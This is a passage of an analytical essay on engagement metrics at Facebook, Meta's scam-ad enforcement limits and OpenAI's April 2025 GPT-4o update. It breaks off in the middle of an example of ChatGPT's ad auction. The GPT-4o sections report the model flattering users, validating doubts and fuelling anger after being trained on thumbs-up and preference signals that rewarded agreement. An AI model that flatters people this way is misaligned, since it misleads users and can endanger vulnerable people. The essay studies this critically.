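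In tests from August 2018, the new ranking reduced time spent, as Facebook had predicted. It also slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Zuckerberg gave up some time spent but gained on two other measures of engagement that the company valued. A rule against optimising for time spent would have permitted the new ranking.

### Angry posts, and what Facebook did about them

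Complaints began within months. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook executive to say that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti also had a commercial reason to dislike the change, since BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of that year.

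Facebook's own staff reached similar conclusions. A team of data scientists wrote that the approach was having "unhealthy side effects" on political posts, news and other public material. Others found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%.

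Some of this is weak evidence, since political parties have a strong incentive to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. The change also did some good. According to a memo cited by Hagey and Horwitz, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But according to the memos, the harm from emphasizing comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

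The points were also a poor measure of meaning. Until 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted 15 times as much as a like, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The system set no upper limit on a post's score. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

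Staff proposed several fixes. The most important concerned "downstream MSI", a component that raised a post's position if the algorithm predicted that people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this component reduced the spread of false content about civic affairs and health.

| Proposed repair | Decision | Reported effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|
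| Weaken downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Adopted in spring 2020 | None reported |
| Weaken it for other subjects too | Not adopted broadly in 2020; Zuckerberg allowed tests | Feared loss of MSI, size not reported |
| Give emoji reactions less weight | Cut from 5 to 4 in 2018; deeper cuts refused in 2019; cut to 1.5 in 2020 | None reported |
| Give the angry reaction no weight | Refused in 2019; adopted in September 2020 | Users' activity did not change |
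| Cap the weight of live video at 60, down from as much as 600 | Adopted after the US Capitol riot of January 2021 | None reported |

The decision on downstream MSI is the clearest case of Facebook putting engagement ahead of a proposed protection. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, briefed Zuckerberg in April 2020 and wrote afterwards: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The following year, Facebook began expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

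Executives refused the 2019 proposals on the angry reaction, but the documents don't give protecting engagement as the reason. One employee explained that "the voice of caution won out" when Facebook decided against treating some emotions differently from others, and colleagues pointed out that anger can also drive protests against corrupt governments. Facebook removed the reaction from the formula at least a year after the proposals. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site didn't measurably change.

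The angry reaction has probably received more attention than it deserves. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that the extra weight applied to all five new emojis, including "love". People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, or about 147 likes for every "angry". Comments and reshares carried more weight, and Facebook was slower to change how it treated them.

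Haugen told the US Senate that Facebook had declined to make adjustments because they would have reduced its profits, according to a letter from the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee (2021). In a note quoted by ABC News (2021), Zuckerberg replied that Facebook had made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on the site, and asked, "Is that something a company focused on profits over people would do?" He added that advertisers don't want their ads beside angry content. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) objected that the newspaper had quoted selectively, and that a company does not ignore research when it rejects a researcher's idea because of its drawbacks.

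Clegg's general point is fair, because any company that tests thousands of changes will reject most of them, and leaked memos over-represent the people who lost the argument. Zuckerberg's reply is accurate about time spent, but it doesn't address Stepanov's memo, according to which he would not give up interaction. Advertisers' dislike of angry content is also a weak defense, since they can object to the post next to their ad and still pay for the larger audience that a livelier site attracts.

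In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied Twitter from outside the company. They examined whether engagement ranking has the same effects there as on Facebook and what users themselves would prefer, two questions that can't be answered from Facebook's documents. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect tweets from the top of each person's feed and the tweets that person would have seen in chronological order. The participants then rated both sets.

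Of the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those shown in time order. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political tweets and 38% of those in time order. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political tweets. Because each person rated both versions of their own feed, differences between users can't explain the result. When the researchers re-ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, anger fell, but people might also have seen less from the side they disagreed with.

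Engagement and users' wishes don't always conflict, even at Facebook. Its analytics team reported in 2022 that sending people fewer notifications reduced their use of the app at first but increased it in the long run. As with Google's research on ad load, a company that looked only at a short test would have made the wrong choice for both itself and its users. But a long test helps only when the company's and users' interests eventually align, and Facebook's memos don't suggest that they would have aligned on downstream MSI.

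In March 2026 two juries found against Meta in cases about harm to young people. A New Mexico jury decided that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over the design of their apps. At the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer showed Zuckerberg emails from 2014 and 2015 in which he had set goals for increasing time spent. Zuckerberg testified that the company had since changed its approach. The emails don't contradict him, because they predate the 2018 change.

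### A limit on what fighting fraud could cost

Meta's advertising rules ban scams and illegal products. The number of points a comment gets in the feed ranking is a matter of taste, but nobody at Meta argues for allowing fraud. The company still has to decide how hard to look for it and how many honest advertisers it is willing to block by mistake.

In November 2025 Reuters described internal Meta documents on those decisions. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. Late in 2024 Meta had projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. In another document, it estimated that its users saw 15 billion scam ads a day with clear signs of fraud. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10.1% figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later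 arrived at a lower number but declined to give it.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Suppose the systems correctly give each of 100 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent. Banning them all would remove about 90 fraudsters and 10 honest businesses, but the 95% rule lets all 100 stay. Some caution is reasonable, because a mistaken ban can ruin a small company, but this threshold leaves nearly all of the risk from uncertain cases with the people who see the ads.

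Likely fraudsters who fell below the threshold had to bid more to win Meta's ad auctions. This should reduce the number of scam ads, but Meta also earns more from each one that still runs. Stone said tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, which suggests the penalty was not only a way to profit from fraud. Meta was also more lenient with large customers. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open.

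According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager wrote. The limit included revenue lost when the team mistakenly blocked honest ads. Stone said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

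Meta estimated that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. Even if the team never made a mistake, the $135 million limit would cover only about 4% of that. Holmstrom and Milgrom expected employers to protect hard-to-measure work by restricting whatever competes with it, but if the document is accurate, Meta restricted the protective work because it competed with revenue. Meta's published ban on scams did not change, so someone reading its rules could not have known about the limit.

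According to the same documents, Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and other prohibited ads to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and to 5.8% in 2027. Stone said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. But users don't recognise or report every scam, and in 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages.

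Meta's business in China shows that stronger enforcement can reduce revenue from banned content. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion in 2024 on ads aimed at people in other countries, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Then, after what a document calls an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause its work, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

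At 2024 levels of spending, the difference between 19% and 9% is worth roughly $1.8 billion a year, assuming no honest advertiser buys the space instead. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had said. But in May 2025, when an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind a group of accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of those ads. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

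Horwitz also tested the system. He told agencies that he wanted to break Meta's rules, then bought ads through them promising a 10% return every week. The ads reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's software offered to improve the ads with AI and suggested the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

The documents also show that Meta knew it could stop banned fraudsters from simply returning under new names by checking every advertiser's identity. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8% of revenue in lost advertising. It could have introduced the checks in any country within six weeks, but chose to wait until the law required them. Google, which also depends on advertising, began checking all its advertisers in 2020 and has now verified more than 90% of them, so dependence on advertising can't fully explain Meta's choice. Stone said verification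 was only one of several tools, and that verified advertisers now provide 70% of Meta's revenue.

Taiwan required platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta rushed to comply. The Taiwanese government says that investment scam ads have since fallen by 96%, though it introduced other measures at the same time. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced such ads by up to 29% in the places that required it. But Meta's systems showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead, which moved the harm there and recovered much of the revenue.

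The disclosures have led to lawsuits in the United States. In October 2026 Rhode Island sued Meta, alleging that it had profited from scam ads and helped to create them (Stanciuc, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, 2026). In a separate case, Facebook users are arguing in a federal appeals court that Meta "has the capacity to combat deceptive Facebook ads" (MediaPost, *Facebook Users To Court*, 2026). In a scam-ad case in September 2026, Meta argued that its terms of service "do not promise that Meta will accomplish the impossible task" of keeping every misleading ad from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). No platform that accepts ads from strangers can block every misleading one, but this defence doesn't answer the complaint that Meta limited how much it would spend on trying.

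## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: return visits against an internal warning

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT carried no ads then, and free users who came back more often used more computing power without bringing in immediate revenue. OpenAI still wanted people to come back, so the episode shows that engagement can influence a company even without advertisers.

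Before the update, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company's staff provided much of what the public knows about how it came to release a sycophantic model anyway. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

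### How return visits became a yardstick

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the Times that this "was controversial at the time". OpenAI's researchers had judged their work by whether demonstrations impressed people, and some asked why it mattered whether anyone used the product. By April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

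OpenAI had commercial reasons to care about return visits even without advertising. It needed billions of dollars from investors for chips, data centres and staff, and it had to show them that ChatGPT could become a lucrative business. That meant getting more people to use it and more people to pay for it.

### HH wins its test

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They chose the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety and A/B tested them with some users. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

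HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the check. One member told the Times that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

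OpenAI described a vaguer warning in its account of 2 May. It wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though some testers worried about the change in tone and style and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The two versions may be compatible, since a tester can object to gushing language without calling it sycophancy. But the difference matters for judging the decision, because overruling vague unease is a smaller failure than overruling people who have named the problem and set up a channel to discuss it.

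In both accounts, the positive response from users decided the matter. OpenAI wrote that it had to choose whether to hold back an update because of its testers' subjective impressions when the test results were good. It released the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

The company began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". ChatGPT's most vocal users complained almost at once. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, saying the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively.

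By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI withdrew HH, its most sycophantic version, within days, and hundreds of millions of people a day went back to using GG, which dated from late March. OpenAI said that GG gave "more balanced responses", which was true in comparison with HH. But Altman, the chief executive, had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

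### How a thumbs-up became flattery

OpenAI traced the failure to several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. They covered user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. The feedback change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This reward is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

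OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, but an invented example shows how they can change which answer training favours. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs-based signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average, which is the flattering one if the thumbs-based signal gets more than 40% of the weight.

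| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 85% | 15% | 0.76 | 0.63 | Candid |
| 70% | 30% | 0.71 | 0.66 | Candid |
| 55% | 45% | 0.67 | 0.69 | Flattering |

The flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs-based signal has more than 40% of the weight. Three teams could each move 15 percentage points of weight to user feedback, find that the candid answer still scored higher, and produce a model that flatters users when they combined their changes. The actual update was more complicated because some changes didn't involve rewards. Memory, for instance, lets ChatGPT use facts from earlier conversations. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

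OpenAI could have caught the problem with a test for sycophancy, but its release process didn't include one. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and direct harm. Its rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. The Model Spec therefore discouraged a behaviour that nobody had to measure before a launch, while the A/B test produced numbers in favour of HH. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's building contractor, who works carelessly because the homeowner can measure only speed.

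### Training on what users choose

OpenAI was already using users' approval to train GPT-4o before it added the thumbs-based reward. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes how ChatGPT showed people two answers millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. Staff turned these choices into a training signal and called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

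Early versions of GPT-4o that had a lot of this training were not appreciably better on OpenAI's internal tests of science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people put the same question to two models and vote for the better answer. OpenAI's training data had come from the same kind of comparison. One person who worked on the model explained that a company can train a model to share users' preferences in these comparisons and "max out the score". A high ranking on LM Arena therefore showed that people liked GPT-4o's answers, but not that the answers were more accurate or useful.

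The method also appeared to bring people back. OpenAI tracked the model's contribution to daily active users on internal dashboards and promoted the figures to employees at company meetings. One person told Schechner and colleagues that the increase was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump". This is one anonymous recollection, and other changes at the time could also have affected the number of daily users. The return rates for HH are better evidence because they came from an A/B test, although neither newspaper reported the size of the difference.

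Meta's experiment with heart reactions left open whether training a chatbot to win approval makes people use it more. HH suggests it can. Some OpenAI staff had warned that overusing signals of user approval could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates because the model was popular.

### What OpenAI said it was optimising for

OpenAI had evidence about heavy use before it released HH. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often.

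After the study, safety researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. They were unsure how hard to press the product team for the feature, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea lapsed for months, until OpenAI learned how severely some users had suffered.

OpenAI introduced break reminders on 4 August 2025. In the announcement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it judged success less by time spent or clicks than by whether people had done what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often "a sign it worked". OpenAI also said it tracked return visits over a day, a week and a month, and took them as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful.

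HH is a counterexample to that last claim. People returned to it more often than to the alternatives, but OpenAI decided within days that it was worse. Return visits are still a reasonable proxy for many purposes, though a flattering model can also increase them.

The August statement also would not have ruled out HH, which had won on users' preferences and daily return visits, not on time spent or clicks. Similarly, Facebook's 2018 promise allowed the company to give up time spent while pursuing other kinds of engagement. OpenAI's firmer January 2026 rule against optimising for time spent doesn't mention return visits either.

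OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company was building ChatGPT "to help users thrive and reach their goals". In its August statement, OpenAI argued that its interests match its users', because people ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe for the long term. It also said that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Those measures could address the weakness that HH exposed if they carry enough weight when they conflict with return visits.

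### A less flattering model and a target for growth

Later that August OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated mental health crises, but less good at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

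Many users disliked the change because they found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend. One told Altman on Reddit that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o were "a measure of success". Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers. It's hard to separate respect for customers' wishes from commercial interest in that decision. Adults can reasonably prefer a warmer assistant, and most who did came to no harm, but the people most attached to GPT-4o also had the strongest reason to keep paying for it.

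From a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI then estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show how many of them would have shown these signs without using ChatGPT. In October, OpenAI said that changes to GPT-5 had cut by 65% the rate of responses that didn't fully follow its mental health guidelines.

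That same month Turley declared an internal emergency, a "Code Orange", and told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had also declared a Code Orange in the spring, over sycophancy.

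In *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), published in his newsletter Platformer, Casey Newton directly linked the two emergencies. He wrote that making ChatGPT less sycophantic had reduced engagement, and that OpenAI had spent much of the rest of the year trying to raise it again without bringing back the harm. Newton discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic. His explanation fits Turley's message, but competition probably mattered too. Google's Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, helped by a popular image generator, while ChatGPT's usage levelled off.

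In early December Altman raised the alert to "code red". He asked staff to focus on ChatGPT and pause other projects, including the Sora video generator and the company's work on advertising. According to Schechner and colleagues, his memo said the top priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and gave first place on LM Arena as an example of where OpenAI should be. He also wanted more personalisation, in which ChatGPT draws on earlier conversations and can mirror a person's tone.

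Altman was asking for more of the kind of training that had helped make GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. He believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits. The company told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback wouldn't have too much influence. A spokeswoman said it balanced feedback with "expert review, multiple safety systems, and extensive testing", which let it make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

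This defence is plausible. User feedback can reveal faults that experts miss, and in the invented example above it does no damage at a weight of 15%. OpenAI had also learned what happens when user feedback has too much weight. But the right weight depends on what the other signals can detect, and outsiders can't see the weights or the results of the expert reviews. The chief executive sent the memo during an emergency over market share, so any employee who thought the weight was too high would have had to argue against the company's first priority.

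### GPT-4o's retirement and the plan for adult content

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model the previous summer because some subscribers wanted more time to move tasks such as creative work to a new one. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Free users couldn't choose it, so that figure probably understates its following. If about one user in eighteen pays, 0.1% of all users is nearly 2% of subscribers. Still, so few people used GPT-4o that OpenAI gave up little by retiring it, and the commercial risk was much smaller than when it released GPT-5 as the default for everyone.

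OpenAI's plan for adult content is a better test of whether the company would give up engagement. In 2021 it banned outside developers from using its technology for adult content. Before the ban, its staff had seen people become dependent on companions in Replika, an app that ran on an OpenAI model. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

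In October 2025, the month of the 5% goal, Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He said OpenAI had dealt with the worst of the mental health problems. OpenAI delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. The company said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, as reported in Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

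In this case, internal objections helped stop a feature that would probably have increased use. The objectors had advantages that the Model Behavior team lacked in April 2025. They had months instead of days, the public already knew about the plan, and some objectors were investors. Because investors objected, dropping the feature may also have been the better business decision.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

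Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place" when he needed help (Los Angeles Times, 2025). In November, lawyers filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. They claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative (Fortune, 2025).

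HH was available for only a few days, and these cases are not mainly about it. Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH was released. Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died at the end of May, a month after OpenAI withdrew it. His parents allege that GPT-4o gave him fatal advice about drugs and that OpenAI had removed safety measures to maximise engagement (PPC Land, 2026). If the allegations are right, the danger lay in GPT-4o more generally, and withdrawing HH did not end it. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

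In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve product liability cases against OpenAI to be handled together in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A federal court has also let a family continue its suit against the company over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

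State governments later sued OpenAI too, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but they also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas brought its own case that month, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

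OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, and Altman has said that people in a fragile psychiatric state "can get into a worse one" with a model like GPT-4o. The company says nobody yet knows how much AI contributes to these crises or whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. Some doctors reply that a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear can trigger or worsen delusions. The complaints alone can't establish how much the chatbot contributed, since they contain one side's allegations and concern people whose lives differed in many other ways.

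KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported that the families' cases were still before the San Francisco court at the start of December 2026. The suits could make public the Slack messages in which OpenAI's testers discussed sycophancy, as the Justice Department's case against Google did with the search team's emails. Those messages would show how clearly the testers had described the problem before the launch.

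### A rule overridden or an error corrected?

There is a fairly strong case that HH was an honest error. OpenAI withdrew it within days, although users in the A/B test had liked it and neither OpenAI nor the Times reports that return visits fell after the release. The company admitted in a detailed published account that the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and its next major model was less flattering even though many customers complained. A company that cared only about daily active users would have had little reason to do most of this.

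Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks. HH was widely mocked online, so keeping it would also have had a commercial cost. OpenAI also kept GG, and with it some of the sycophancy, to preserve other improvements. GPT-5 is the best evidence of a sacrifice, but OpenAI gave subscribers their old model back within weeks and set a growth target within about two months.

The other reading, that a metric overrode a rule, describes the launch itself better. OpenAI's staff could launch the update without repealing or reinterpreting the Model Spec's guidance on sycophancy. They only had to treat the A/B test as stronger evidence than the testers' objection, which they could regard as an impression. The same thing could happen at a company with no interest in engagement, if its staff trusted numbers too much. But OpenAI had chosen to count return visits, which gave HH one of its main advantages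 in the comparison.

Both readings can be true of different decisions. In April OpenAI let a metric outweigh its own guidance, and in the following months it corrected much of the damage. But it kept the metric, and by December its chief executive was again asking for more training on users' preferences, this time with tests and expert reviews meant to restrain that training.

In its May account, OpenAI promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could now block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". HH would have been such a case. The best evidence that the promise works would be OpenAI withholding another A/B test winner because its testers think something is off.

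## ChatGPT's advertising principles and the system built around them

ChatGPT had no ads when OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, and Sam Altman had said he would rather keep it that way. At Harvard University in May 2024, he called ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort" for OpenAI's business, according to The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026). His reason was much like Brin and Page's. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026) quotes him as saying that ads "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives" with those of the company providing the service.

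Altman was stating a preference, though, and OpenAI had not promised to avoid ads. "I'm not saying OpenAI would never consider ads," he said in the same talk, as quoted by Windows Central. By December 2024, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was discussing them as a possibility (eWeek's *OpenAI’s CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It ‘Last Resort’*). The following May, OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had run the grocery delivery company Instacart after a decade at Meta, as Digiday reported. Altman's tone also became more favorable. He later said there was probably "some cool ad product" that would be "a net win to the user", according to Search Engine Land.

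Costs pushed OpenAI toward advertising. It took in $20 billion in 2025, but its computing cost an estimated $9 billion or more, and it projected $115 billion of capital spending by 2029, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Most of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites internal documents obtained by The Information that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. When Altman confirmed the plan for ads in January 2026, he cited the cost of infrastructure and the need to serve people who prefer not to pay, Storyboard18 reported. Neither reason addresses the objection he had raised in 2024, which OpenAI tried to answer with a set of principles.

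### Which of the five principles can outsiders check?

Simo published the principles on 16 January 2026. OpenAI calls them mission alignment, answer independence, conversation privacy, choice and control, and long-term value. Most combine several promises, some much easier to check than others.

| Promise | Principle | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI labels ads and keeps them separate from answers | Answer independence | A free account |
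| OpenAI will always offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan | Choice and control | The list of plans |
| Users can turn off personalisation and clear the data used for ads | Choice and control | An account to find the settings; internal records to confirm what they do |
| OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them user data | Conversation privacy | Advertisers' accounts of what they receive, plus contracts and data records |
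| Ads do not influence answers | Answer independence | Comparisons of many answers, plus training records |
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent | Long-term value | Internal goals, test results and training records |
| OpenAI puts user trust and experience before revenue | Long-term value | Records of decisions in which they conflicted |
| Advertising always supports OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity | Mission alignment | No clear test |

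The answer independence principle promises that ads will be labeled, which is the easiest promise to check because anyone can see a label. It also promises that ads won't influence answers, which is one of the hardest to check because users can't know what ChatGPT would have answered if OpenAI sold no ads.

*Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a setting that lets free users turn off ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. A researcher could use this setting to test whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers by asking the same questions from free accounts with and without ads, repeating each one many times because answers vary, and counting how often ChatGPT recommends an advertiser's product. A consistent difference would be strong evidence that ads influence answers. But finding no difference wouldn't rule out a commercial bias introduced in training, since both sets of accounts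 would be using the same model.

OpenAI said it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. It described both protections as conditions of its test, and they were never among the five principles. In February it wrote that it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature".

### How the system chooses an ad

OpenAI published a technical account of its ad system on 21 October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarised it the next day. Suppose a parent on the free plan asks what to pack for a first camping trip with two small children.

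1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, such as "family tent", and into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. The system searches its indexes for ads whose embeddings are close to the conversation's. It accepts approximate matches, which are much faster to find than exact ones.
3. A language model trained for the job interprets the conversation and nominates candidate ads.
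4. Separate checks cover each candidate's eligibility, relevance and engagement. Filters apply targeting and policy rules, manage advertisers' budgets and remove duplicates.
5. An auction, not the language model, decides which ad to place and what the advertiser pays.
6. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise the ad appears below the answer, and another model writes a neutral introduction to it.

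The services, models and code that do this are separate from those that write the answer, so the parent still gets the packing list on time if the ad system fails.

Advertisers can influence the matching by supplying "context hints" that describe the conversations where their products might be relevant, although a hint doesn't guarantee a placement. They also set a maximum bid. *Ads in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page for advertisers, recommends starting at $3 to $5 a click and describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". OpenAI's exact formula isn't public, but the simplest version works like a search auction, with a relevance score in place of the estimated chance of a click. Here are three invented bidders for the camping conversation.

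| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent shop | $4.00 | 0.9 | 3.60 |
| Travel insurer | $5.00 | 0.6 | 3.00 |
| Campsite booking site | $3.00 | 0.8 | 2.40 |

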